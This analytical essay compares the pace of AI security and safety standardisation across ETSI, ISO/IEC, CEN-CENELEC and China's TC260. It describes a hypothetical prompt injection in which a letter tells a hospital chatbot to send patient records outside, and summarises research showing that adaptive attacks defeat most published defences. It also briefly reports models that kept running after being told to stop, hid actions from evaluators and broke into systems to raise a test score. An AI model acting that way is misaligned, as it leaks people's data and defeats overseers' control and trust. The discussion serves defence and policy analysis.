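| EN 304 223 | Developers | "Should" | The same six | Separate requirement ("shall") |

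The six items are the sources of the training data, the system's intended scope and limits, its guardrails, how long to keep the information, how often to review it, and how the system might fail. The 2023 sentence that lists them has 39 words, 33 of which reappear in the same order in EN 304 223. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and the string changes if anyone alters the file. A hospital can use one to check that the model it received is the one the developer released.

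A provision on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other programs use a model, changed slightly more. The 2023 guidelines advised providers to apply "appropriate controls" against attacks through an API. DSIT made this a requirement, dropped "appropriate" and added the example of limiting how often a customer can query the model, which makes the model harder to reverse engineer. ETSI (2025) kept DSIT's wording in the technical specification, and the European Standard has it too.

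Five of the code's thirteen headings also match the 2023 guidelines word for word, including "Secure your supply chain". The code added some new material, such as a final stage for disposing of data and models. ETSI made mostly small edits, such as changing "UK consumers" to "consumers" and adding notes on how the roles correspond to those in the EU's AI Act. It overlooked a mention of "the voluntary Code", meaning the British one, in its European Standard's definition of end-users, and the standard doesn't list that code among its references.

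The NCSC led the first version with CISA, and DSIT and the NCSC wrote the second, so British officials supplied most of the text. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) also credits experts from SC 27, SC 42, SG17 and JTC 21, but doesn't specify what each contributed.

The shared wording helps explain why national bodies could approve EN 304 223 so quickly, but sustained government backing may also have helped. According to Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, DSIT and BSI held briefings and listening sessions while European national bodies were considering the draft. A safety text with the same two years of government backing and three earlier versions might also have passed quickly.

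### Ready-made lists of attacks

Drafters of AI security standards can also draw on three public catalogues. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning provides agreed names and definitions. It distinguishes poisoning from evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. ATLAS, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists attackers' aims, methods and past cases. NCSC and CISA describe it as modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The AI Exchange, run by the software security organisation OWASP, adds advice on countering each threat.

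EN 304 223 lists relevant publications under most of its thirteen principles. The table counts how many principles cite each source.

| Source | Principles citing it |
|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | 10 |
| 2023 guidelines | 7 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 5 |
| NIST taxonomy | 1 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 1 |

ETSI cites ISO/IEC 27001 only once, under the principle on managing threats and risks. It relied more visibly on newer material about AI, much of it from outside the formal standards bodies. But citations are a poor measure of borrowing, since the principle on monitoring a system's behaviour takes its heading from the 2023 guidelines without citing them.

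OWASP has also offered text directly to other committees. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* lists contributions of 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and 50 to prEN 18282, the security standard supporting the AI Act. The project claims on its home page that the Exchange "shaped" both documents.

It is unclear how much the committees kept. In the draft of prEN 18282, the clauses from the general framework to the documentation requirements fill about 26 pages, so JTC 21 probably didn't keep all fifty pages at full length. Van der Veer (2025), in *OWASP's role in standardization*, told OWASP's board in February 2025 that the working group had approved the text and that it had gone to the Commission and EU countries for consultation. The public enquiry opened fifteen months later, so the draft also had time to change. For ISO/IEC 27090, no comparison of OWASP's 70 pages with the published text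 is available. Even if SC 27 used most of them, it still needed about four years.

The same few people carry this knowledge between organisations. In *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (February 2024), van der Veer listed his work on ISO/IEC 27090, its companion on privacy, the JTC 21 security group and several OWASP projects. He was also advising ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Britain's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (DSIT, 2025) records that DSIT hired John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-led another OWASP project, for its accompanying guide. OWASP AI Exchange also lists him as a contributor.

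This overlap makes it easier to keep documents consistent, but it also means that several standards can repeat one small group's judgement. The expertise is not widespread either. DSIT reported that respondents to the British consultation warned that the market might lack the skills to put the code into practice.

### AI as software

The best-known assessment of how far older standards apply to AI is *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* by Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023), which ENISA published more than three years ago. They reasoned that AI is essentially software, so measures that protect software can also protect AI, with guidance on how to apply them. They concluded that ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27002 and the quality standard ISO 9001 could partly reduce the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems.

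Data poisoning was one of their examples. Quality standards already covered unauthorised changes to data, but under the name "data manipulation", so a reader looking for protection against poisoning might miss those standards. Short guidance could link the two terms.

Bezombes and colleagues also found four main gaps:

- an organisation can comply with ISO/IEC 27001 without anyone having analysed the threats to a particular AI system
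- standards did not fully cover how to trace data and model components through their often complicated histories
- standards lacked suitable metrics and tests for machine learning, which makes some errors even when nobody attacks it
- research on defences against poisoning and deceptive inputs was still too immature to standardise fully

Later documents have filled some of these gaps. Under EN 304 223, a developer that trains on public data must document where the data came from, and should record each page's address and when it collected the page. If someone reports that a medical website carried false dosage tables one week in March, the company behind the hospital chatbot can check whether it copied the site that week.

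CEN-CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) goes further on poisoning, with clauses on both countermeasures and tests. It leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards and takes its definitions of "attack", "confidentiality", "integrity" and "availability" from ISO/IEC 27000. But it acknowledges that defences are more mature for some types of AI system than for others. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

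Borrowing terms from older standards can also mislead. The draft notes that "data manipulation" in an older standard, ISO/IEC 19761, can refer to poisoning. But the definition it quotes covers almost any processing of data, including harmless processing, and doesn't describe an attack.

Experts still defend the general idea of reusing existing cybersecurity knowledge for AI. Cadzow (2025), in *AI Security Standards*, told a workshop that the core principles of confidentiality, integrity and availability "still apply", although he expected integrity to be harder to verify because the data keep changing. His view doesn't independently confirm ENISA's conclusion, since he co-wrote the ENISA study and chairs TC SAI.

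Cadzow also recalled that when ETSI's earlier group began, there was no common understanding of what counted as an attack on AI. That group started in 2019 and spent years on reports about threats, data supply chains and possible countermeasures before TC SAI took over its programme. These experts had a method and a vocabulary from cybersecurity, but they still had to work out much of what was specific to AI.

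### Measuring attacks and measuring harm

AI safety standards can draw less on existing cybersecurity knowledge when evaluators can't agree on how to measure a harm. In security, the owner of a system can usually decide in advance who may read or change what, and a tester can then try to break those rules. For safety, someone first has to decide which outcomes count as harmful and how to score them. NCSC and CISA put tests of safety and fairness outside the scope of their guidelines, so they didn't have to make those decisions.

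Fairness is an example of how hard the choice can be. Suppose a hospital's AI system flags patients who may have a disease, and the hospital tests it on two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group 200 people are ill, and in the second 500 are. In both groups, the system flags 80 per cent of the ill patients, and 80 per cent of the people it flags are ill.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
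| Ill | 200 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 100 |
| Healthy | 800 | 500 |
| Share of healthy people wrongly flagged | 5% | 20% |

The system treats the groups equally by two reasonable measures, but a healthy person in the second group is four times as likely to get a false alarm. As long as the disease is more common in one group and the system makes mistakes, no adjustment can make all three measures equal. A committee has to choose which measures to prioritize, and knowing more about the software won't settle that choice.

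Many safety problems are easier than this. Pharmacists can check a chatbot's answers about drug interactions against established references, and engineers have decades of experience with protective functions in machinery. In 2025, TC SAI was considering a report on how these functional safety methods apply to AI.

Security also has measurement problems. Bezombes and colleagues found that researchers' results on defences were often impossible to compare, so it wasn't always clear which defences worked under which conditions. Security's advantage from existing knowledge is therefore clearest when compared with fairness and similar harms, and much less clear when compared with safety as a whole.

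### Where older methods fail

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack that security engineers know how to prevent. An attacker might type part of a command in SQL, a common database language, into a form field meant for a surname. If the website inserts the entry directly into its own command, the database runs the attacker's command too. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so the database never treats the surname as an instruction.

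Now suppose the hospital chatbot can read uploaded letters and send messages to staff. An attacker hides a line in a letter telling the chatbot to forward the patient's records to an outside address. The chatbot's language model receives the hospital's instructions, the patient's question and the letter as one stream of text. Developers can label the letter as data and train the model to ignore commands in it, but the model may follow them anyway.

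In December 2025, the month ETSI adopted EN 304 223, the NCSC warned against treating prompt injection as equivalent to SQL injection. Its blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argued that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. The NCSC advised developers to make attacks less likely and to limit the damage when one succeeds.

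*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), published that autumn, supports the warning. It tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these rates may not hold for current systems. Testers should still assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which is a long-standing principle in security.

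Older knowledge also helps limit the damage. Engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs. EN 304 223 applies this principle to AI by requiring developers and operators to restrict what an AI system may do in other systems. If the hospital's software blocks messages to outside addresses, the records can't be sent there, even if the model follows the hidden line in the letter. However, tight restrictions also make an assistant less useful.

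There is much less to copy for the attack itself, as the European texts show. The introduction to EN 304 223 names indirect prompt injection as a risk that sets AI apart from other software, but none of the provisions do. Its requirements on withstanding attacks and restricting access cover the risk only in general terms. JTC 21's draft defines both direct prompt injection, which the user types in, and indirect prompt injection, which arrives through other material such as the letter. For data poisoning and four other kinds of threat, the draft has a separate heading for each type of measure, from prevention to control. But its clause on threats to generative AI is only about a page long and has no such headings.

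## Are security standards less tied to political values?

The last of the four explanations is that AI security raises fewer disputes about political values than AI safety does. This is largely true of standards that protect a system from theft and tampering, but not when a state's idea of security includes what the system tells people, as China's does. Some kinds of safety also raise few such disputes, so whether a standard raises them depends more on whether it covers fairness or political content than on whether it concerns safety or security.

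### Agreeing on a loss

Suppose an American, a Chinese and a French delegate are drafting a standard on model theft. All three regard it as a loss if someone steals a model that a company in their own country spent years developing. They may disagree about how the model should answer questions about Taiwan or religion, but they can write rules on encryption and access without settling that. The same is true of standards for confidentiality, integrity and availability in general, because these help owners enforce their decisions about access, whatever those decisions are.

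Delegates can write most of a security standard without settling political questions, but not all of it. Somebody has to decide who counts as authorised, and one government may want its police to have access that another would call a backdoor. Value judgements are harder to set aside when drafting a fairness standard, because they are its subject.

### Fifty interviews about fairness

The main evidence that values make some standards hard to agree on comes from Roberts and Ziosi's fifty interviews. They spoke to people who write standards, people in competing industry groups, and people in government and companies who use standards. They wanted this range because standards writers have an interest in their own institutions. One interviewee said that to some standards writers "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

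Many of the experts doubted that standards bodies could handle fairness. Committees have little experience of moral disagreement because they expect members to argue on technical grounds. One expert said that in their usual work on devices, committees can specify a measurement and a way to tell whether the device is safe, but what counts as fair depends on the circumstances. Other experts thought committees could offer technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position.

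One interviewee gave the example of the American four-fifths rule for hiring. Under this rule, selecting one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group may indicate discrimination. An employer that hires 50 of 100 male applicants would need to hire at least 40 of 100 female applicants to meet the threshold. The interviewee said that using a standard that followed this rule would be illegal under British equality law.

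That is one expert's reading of the law, and Roberts and Ziosi don't set out the legal reasoning. But Britain and the United States are close allies, and their security agencies readily endorsed the same AI security guidelines in 2023. If they can't share a fairness rule, the obstacle isn't rivalry, and it may not be a difference in values either, since two officials with identical views on fairness would still have to follow different laws.

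Committees have nevertheless published on bias. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from 2021, treats bias as a special case of an accuracy problem and doesn't deal directly with fairness. In the earlier example of the hospital system, a committee could agree to count false alarms separately for each group without deciding whether a gap between rates of 5 and 20 per cent is acceptable. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and notes that documents like TR 24027 often stop short of precise numerical thresholds. Safety committees, like security committees, can therefore leave the value judgement to the reader. Doing so let ISO and IEC publish on bias about five years before they published ISO/IEC 27090.

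Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also described three difficulties besides values: weak incentives to adopt standards, unequal participation and the speed of AI development. None of these three is specific to safety. Even experts who agree about fairness would struggle to reduce bias in language models, because most existing methods suit systems that sort people into categories, not systems that write text.

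### Accidents and catastrophes

Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness as a case study and don't claim that it represents other subjects. Accidents look quite different from fairness. Zhao (2026) explains in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* that, under ISO/IEC Guide 51, a product is safe if any risk it still carries is tolerable. The guide measures risk by how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Values still affect what counts as "tolerable". Two countries may agree that a robot arm must not crush a worker's hand but disagree on whether one injury in ten million hours of operation is acceptable.

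Countries with very different politics share standards for preventing accidents. Zhao lists Chinese counterparts to the international standards on the functional safety of electronic systems and of road vehicles, and on driver-assistance functions that can cause harm without any fault. Countries can agree that brakes should work without sharing a view of democracy. On this evidence, accident prevention is closer to security than to fairness in how much it depends on political values.

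Catastrophic risk doesn't seem to divide countries by values either. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) calls for research into consensus rules on catastrophic AI risks and for AI to stay under human control. It describes reports of models that kept running after a user told them to stop, hid what they had done from evaluators, and broke into real outside systems to improve a test score. American and European researchers worry about the same behaviour.

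Rivals may still find it hard to agree on rules against accidents or loss of control because their interests conflict, as in the restraint game, but that conflict would remain even if the two governments had identical values. Differences in political values can explain slow agreement on fairness, but they give no reason to expect slow agreement on these risks.

### One Chinese word for both

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, which also complicates any comparison that includes China. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. English speakers noticed a change of priorities, but both names would normally be translated the same way in Chinese.

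Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, argues that Chinese engineers understand the difference between safety and security but have no short, stable way to express it. Some fixed phrases make the distinction, such as *gongneng anquan* for functional safety and *xinxi anquan* for information security, but "AI *anquan*" does not. He proposes *anbao*, a word that Chinese diplomats use for protecting staff and buildings, as the general term for security. Existing laws and standards would keep their titles.

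He worries that the word *anquan* could lead reviewers to check for the wrong problem. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its self-driving car handles every known hazard, but an attacker could install a false update that changes how the car's sensors react. If the review papers call this an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may recheck the list of hazards without asking how the car verifies its updates.

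The word is also central to Chinese policy. *Anquan* appears 196 times in the Chinese documents that *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) analyses, and it is the best connected term in the published table, ahead of "artificial intelligence". The table's translation is "safety", though "security" would often be just as accurate.

Even TC260 isn't consistent in English. It calls its governance framework a "safety" framework, but the drafters' English title for its main standard on generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, refers to "basic security requirements". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used "safety" instead in its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). CSET reasoned that the standard mainly deals with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.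 Someone counting Chinese agreements on AI security could therefore include or exclude this standard depending on which English title they read.

### What GB/T 45654-2025 requires

GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025 and belongs to a series called "cybersecurity technology". The "T" marks it as recommended, not mandatory, but the standard supports the official registration of AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The drafters included Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

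Some of its requirements would fit into any AI security standard and are largely compatible with ETSI's baseline. Providers have to check their models for backdoors, audit open-source components for vulnerabilities, monitor inputs for injection attacks, and keep the training environment separate from the one where the model runs.

Most of the standard, though, concerns content. It lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of keywords and test questions for them.

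| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, obscenity | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets | – | 20 |
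| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | – | 20 |
| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | – | 20 |

The list mixes very different subjects. If the hospital chatbot wrongly told a patient that two drugs were safe together, the mistake would fall into the last group, and most countries would want to prevent it. Most would also recognise terrorism and defamation as harms. But a European or American delegate could hardly vote for a standard that treats harm to China's national image as a security risk, or one that protects the socialist system from criticism that amounts to "incitement".

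The standard sets numerical thresholds for these categories. A provider must sample a source before collecting training data from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". To test the finished model, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from its question bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks.

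Another test covers refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

Unlike the European security baseline, GB/T 45654-2025 sets pass rates for results, which makes it more demanding in that respect. Chinese drafters could agree on precise numbers for a very political subject because the party and the state had already settled the values behind them. Shared values, or an authority that imposes them, can make a value-laden standard quite easy to write within one country, but agreeing on the list is harder for several countries. CSET also doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given how fast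 Chinese companies release new models.

### TC260's mandatory projects

TC260's new working group on AI security also covers a mixture of subjects. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group, which first met in Zhuhai during the committee's conference from 31 March to 3 April 2026. According to SESEC (2026), the agenda included the security of AI-generated code, the construction of training datasets, the detection of synthetic content and the group's two planned mandatory standards.

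One draft standard covers AI services that interact with users in a human-like way. It deals with data security, content safety and risk management, at a basic and an enhanced level. SESEC reports that participants debated how to keep users from relying too heavily on these services, let them delete what a chatbot has stored about them, and protect children. China's internet regulator issued its final rules on these services in April, and the drafters now have to revise the standard to match. They expect approval for publication in April 2027. An English-speaking committee would probably call most of this safety, and parents in Europe and America have the same worries about children.

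The other covers AI agents, which can operate software and carry out tasks for a user. The internet regulator proposed it and China Mobile leads the drafting. Its provisions cover an agent's identity, the permissions and tools it may use, the data it may collect, and records of what it does, along with some safety duties. Participants objected that the definition of an agent was unclear, that the technology was immature, and that binding rules might hold back innovation. Companies anywhere might raise these objections, and none concerns political values.

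The standardisation authority formally approved the agent project in July. In *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, an article carried by the state news agency Xinhua, Yi (2026) explains that the risks have spread from what AI systems say to what they do on their own, such as leaking information or misusing tools. A separate draft guide covers how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. According to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026), these projects take Chinese AI governance beyond content moderation and training-data controls.

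Rules on agents' permissions should be easier to share with other countries than a list of forbidden opinions. An American bank and a Chinese bank both want to stop an agent from transferring money without permission. Yet governments can agree on the values behind standards and still compete over who writes them. Yi also presents the standard as a way to win China more influence over international rules on agents, in what the article calls a period of strategic competition.

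### "Information security" at the United Nations

Diplomats have argued for years about whether security includes control of content. In 2009, China, Russia and their partners in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security body, signed the *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*. It defines information security as the protection of individuals, society and the state from threats and "other negative impacts" in the information space. Its six main threats include information that harms another state's political and social system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". An annex also lists information that distorts the picture of a state's politics or foreign policy.

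The same list includes cybercrime and attacks on infrastructure. A Western government could accept those parts of the agreement without much trouble, but the definition groups them with the control of speech.

Two years later, China and Russia took a similar idea to the UN. With Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, they proposed a voluntary code of conduct (Li, Churkin and colleagues, 2011, *Letter dated 12 September 2011*). States that joined would cooperate against criminals and terrorists, but also against information that "undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability". They would promise to respect the freedom to seek and share information, as long as people complied with national laws.

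Many Western countries, including the United States, largely dismissed the code as an attempt to justify state control of the internet and its content, according to CFR's *Will China and Russia’s Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction*. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined the four original sponsors in submitting a revised version (United Nations, *Letter dated 9 January 2015*, 2015). McKune (2015) examined both versions for the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* and raised concerns about their effect on international human rights law.

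Britain objected to the term "information security". In its reply to a UN resolution, the United Kingdom (2013) used "cybersecurity" instead, defining it as preserving the confidentiality, availability and integrity of information. It noted that businesses and standards organisations often used "information security" to mean the same thing, and it kept this definition in 2017. According to a British submission quoted in Cold War Daily's *Cyber security vs information security* (2018), some countries treat information itself as a threat, and Britain feared that they would use the term "information security" to legitimise restrictions on free expression.

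The dispute has continued in the UN's new permanent forum on the subject, the Global Mechanism. At its first plenary session, held in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements on "international information security", according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). *From launch to delivery*, interface's analysis of the preparatory meeting in March, describes the same division between a state-centred approach led by Russia and China and a Western preference for an open, rules-based cyberspace.

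SC 27 has "information security" in its name, but its members have not had to resolve the UN dispute over the term. ISO/IEC 27000 defines information security by the same three properties that Britain uses to define cybersecurity, and ISO/IEC 27001, which China has adopted, builds on that definition. China therefore accepts the narrow meaning at ISO and IEC while promoting the broad one at the UN.

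This is probably the best evidence that security standards are easier to agree on because they are less tied to political values, since the same country behaves differently when the definition leaves content out. It isn't a clean test, because diplomats negotiate at the UN while SC 27 is mostly technical experts, and a code of conduct for states has different consequences from a standard for companies. But the experts would have had a much harder task if ISO/IEC 27001 had required organisations to protect the state's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment".

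### Protecting a system and controlling its answers

Political disputes can enter even the protective side of security. TC260's framework lists the theft of model weights, which also worries American companies, among the risks to AI infrastructure. Under the same heading, it lists countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. The 2009 agreement contained a similar complaint about states that abuse a dominant position in information technology. An American delegate is unlikely to accept that US controls on chip exports are a security threat of the same kind as theft. This dispute is more about power and trade than about fairness or free speech, but it could hold up a standard just as well.

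With that exception, the explanation that security standards are less tied to political values holds when they cover protecting systems, but not when they also cover what a system says. These are harder to separate for AI than for older software, because a language model's guardrails both protect it and limit what it says. TC260's framework describes injection attacks as inputs that lead a model past its guardrails to produce illegal information. Engineers at ETSI would recognise the attack but have a different idea of which information is illegal.

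Suppose hospitals in Lyon and Beijing use the same chatbot. Both want it to ignore hidden instructions to send out patients' records, and their engineers could write a common test for that. But if a user tricks the chatbot into a political answer that damages China's national image, that is a security failure in Beijing under GB/T 45654-2025, while in Lyon the chatbot may have done nothing wrong. Delegates could still agree on how to test whether guardrails hold, as long as the standard let each country decide what they should block.

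## Which explanation fits the record best?

Each of the four explanations fits only some of the cases. All four depend on the subject matter of security standards or on people's existing experience with it. Three rival explanations would apply to standards on any subject. Committees may agree quickly when a text binds nobody, when no company stands to gain or lose much from it, or when a government pushes it through. The first two of these fit the record best, but there are too few cases to distinguish between them.

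### Legal force

Agreeing to a text is easy if you can ignore it afterwards. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) point out in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* that most international standards are not binding, and that companies ignore those they don't find useful. However, the EU and China sometimes write their own standards into regulation.

Suppose the company behind the hospital chatbot dislikes a clause on testing for data poisoning. If the clause is in ETSI's baseline, the company can ignore it and risk losing only the customers who insist on it. If the clause is in prEN 18282, the security standard for the AI Act, and the Commission cites the finished text, following the standard becomes the easiest way to show that a high-risk system complies with the Act. The company could still try to prove compliance another way, but it has a much stronger reason to argue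 about the wording while the committee is drafting.

Legal effect also gives the Commission a reason to get involved. *European standardization in flux* describes "hard and soft mechanisms" that the Commission can use to influence how standards bodies work and what they produce.

The European cases fit this explanation, since ETSI's quick baseline has no legal effect and JTC 21's late standards support a law. But ISO/IEC 27090 is not binding either, and it was still slow, so a lack of legal force is not enough to make agreement quick.

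### Commercial stakes at the Internet Engineering Task Force

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) tests a commercial explanation on far more cases than AI standards can provide. It covers the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards used to run the internet. These standards are voluntary, so differences in legal force can't explain why some took longer than others.

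To illustrate the study's reasoning, suppose two companies have each proposed a design. Each would gain 6 more from having its own design chosen than its rival's, and each has an even chance of winning if the talks continue. Continuing is then worth 3 to each on average, ignoring any loss from delay. If the company with the better design today could pay its rival 3 in cash to accept it, both would have 3 at once and no reason to wait. But committees rarely allow cash payments, so companies offer technical compromises or cheaper licences instead. If half the value of such a concession is lost, the company with the better design has to give up 6 to make its rival 3 better off. It then gains nothing from winning, so both prefer to keep arguing.

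Some delay is useful because designs improve in the meantime. In Simcoe's model, a committee takes too long only if its members want different outcomes and lack a cheap way to compensate the losers.

An earlier version of the paper, Simcoe (2010), tested this using 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. It measured commercial interest by the private sector's share of the organisations on a group's mailing list, which it called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. It then compared standards, which the IETF endorses, with informational and experimental documents, which the IETF publishes through the same process without endorsing them. Companies have little reason to fight over the unendorsed documents. If commercial growth had only made the groups busier, both kinds of document should have slowed down equally.

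Standards took 7.8 days longer, relative to the unendorsed documents, for each percentage-point increase in the private-sector share. The share rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of 234 days, or nearly eight months. The effect fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 days when he corrected for authors possibly moving disputed drafts off the standards track. A second measure of commercial interest, the patents held by the authors' organisations, showed no clear effect in the main comparison.

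The study doesn't show whether security is less prone to such conflict. Simcoe estimates 6.5 days per point for the IETF's security groups, with a standard error of 6.6, so the true effect could be zero or well above the average.

IETF standards make products work together, so choosing one company's design can force others to redesign theirs. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, a company whose patented technology becomes the standard gets royalties and a head start. Most AI security standards don't give any company these advantages, because they describe practices such as recording where training data came from. The commercial explanation therefore predicts little disagreement over ETSI's baseline, but much more over a standard that required one company's method of encrypting model weights.

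### WAPI and 802.11i

A dispute over Wi-Fi shows how a security standard can stall when it affects who makes money. Tech Monitor reported that the Chinese government announced in 2003 that all wireless local networks sold in the country would have to use WAPI, a Chinese method of protecting wireless networks. WAPI was incompatible with 802.11i, the method approved in 2004 by the IEEE, an engineering association that sets Wi-Fi standards.

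To use WAPI, a foreign company had to work with one of eleven Chinese companies, according to a presentation by Ellinger (2006). Intel and others objected strongly, and China postponed the rule after the US government intervened.

China then took WAPI to ISO and IEC. Their telecommunications subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 6, discussed it at several meetings from November 2004 without resolving the dispute. In October 2005 the national bodies began voting on WAPI and 802.11i in parallel. When voting closed in March 2006, InformationWeek reported that 22 per cent had supported WAPI and 86 per cent had supported 802.11i.

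This is close to a controlled comparison, because the two proposals covered the same subject and went through the same procedure, and the same national bodies voted on both in the same months. If agreement depended only on the subject, those bodies should have treated the proposals alike.

Companies had a financial reason to prefer 802.11i because they had already built it into their products, while WAPI could have forced them to redesign those products and take on Chinese partners. But the national bodies gave other reasons for voting against WAPI. Some said its developers had worked in relative secrecy and hadn't disclosed parts of the technology, including security algorithms. A country that distrusted a secret algorithm might have voted no even if its companies stood to lose no money.

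Votes of this kind are usually uneventful, but this dispute began when a competing proposal appeared. A member of the IEEE's working group told IT World Canada that nobody outside the group had previously brought ISO a proposal in this area.

Legal force mattered here too, although the ISO/IEC standard itself would not have been binding. Sheehan and Feldgoise explain that a country can get around the World Trade Organization's rules on international standards by first having its own standard accepted internationally. A vote for WAPI could therefore have helped China revive the rule it had postponed. The commercial threat was largely that WAPI might become compulsory in a huge market.

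The dispute continued after the vote. A Chinese industry group accused WAPI's opponents of "a lot of dirty tricks", according to the Mail & Guardian. The newspaper said China wanted to rely less on foreign technology and give its companies an edge. ISO and IEC published 802.11i in July 2006, but the China National Body later said it would not adopt 802.11i as a national standard because of "security loopholes and structural weaknesses". China submitted WAPI again a few years later and withdrew it in late 2011.

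### New names in London and Washington

Governments can also speed up a standard by paying for the drafting and lobbying for the result, as DSIT did for ETSI's baseline. Political support for security seemed to grow in 2025 and 2026, when Britain and the United States removed the word "safety" from the names of three AI bodies.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, but "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) still warned of risks "from the models themselves", not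 just from people who misuse them.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the US Department of Commerce told it to develop AI security guidelines, help industry write voluntary standards, and work to "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organisations, as the NIST AI Consortium. It now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* lists security among the consortium's aims but not safety, though much of the earlier work will continue.

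Observers disagree about how much the American institute changed. Carvao (2025) sees a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes the same core mission under a new name.

The new names came too late to explain the record. SC 27's work on ISO/IEC 27090 and DSIT's plan for an international standard both began at least a year before Britain renamed its institute. NIST did not expect the renamed consortium to resume work in earnest until August 2026.

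But the new names could distort later counts of safety and security agreements. A standard for testing whether a chatbot helps people make chemical weapons is a safety standard as defined here, because it protects the public from harm the system causes. The British government now treats that risk as a security risk. If Britain and its partners agreed on such a test, many people would count it as another quick agreement on security, even though only the label had changed.

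A government's support for a standard can also make other governments less willing to agree to it. Chinese delegates have little reason to speed up work on a text if its American sponsor has said it wants to dominate international standards.

### Seven explanations and six cases

The table compares what each explanation predicts with what happened. "Hard" means national bodies or a committee rejected the text, or it fell at least eight months behind schedule. ISO/IEC 42001 counts as "easy" because it came out well before ISO/IEC 27090, though this is tentative without a start date. A dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

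| Explanation | EN 304 223 | ISO/IEC 27090 | prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Simon and Speck | WAPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | **Easy:** adopted in 8 months | **Hard:** 17 months behind schedule | **Hard:** over 8 months late for enquiry | **Easy:** published December 2023 | **Hard:** cancelled | **Hard:** voted down |
| Each state wants to protect its own systems | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Easy, wrong | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Easy, wrong |
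| SC 27 and its standards provide a base | – | Easy, wrong | Easy, wrong | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | – |
| Cybersecurity knowledge already exists | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Easy, wrong | – | Easy, wrong | Easy, wrong |
| The text raises few disputes about values | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Easy, wrong | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Easy, wrong |
| Agreement is quick without legal force | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Hard, right | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Hard, right |
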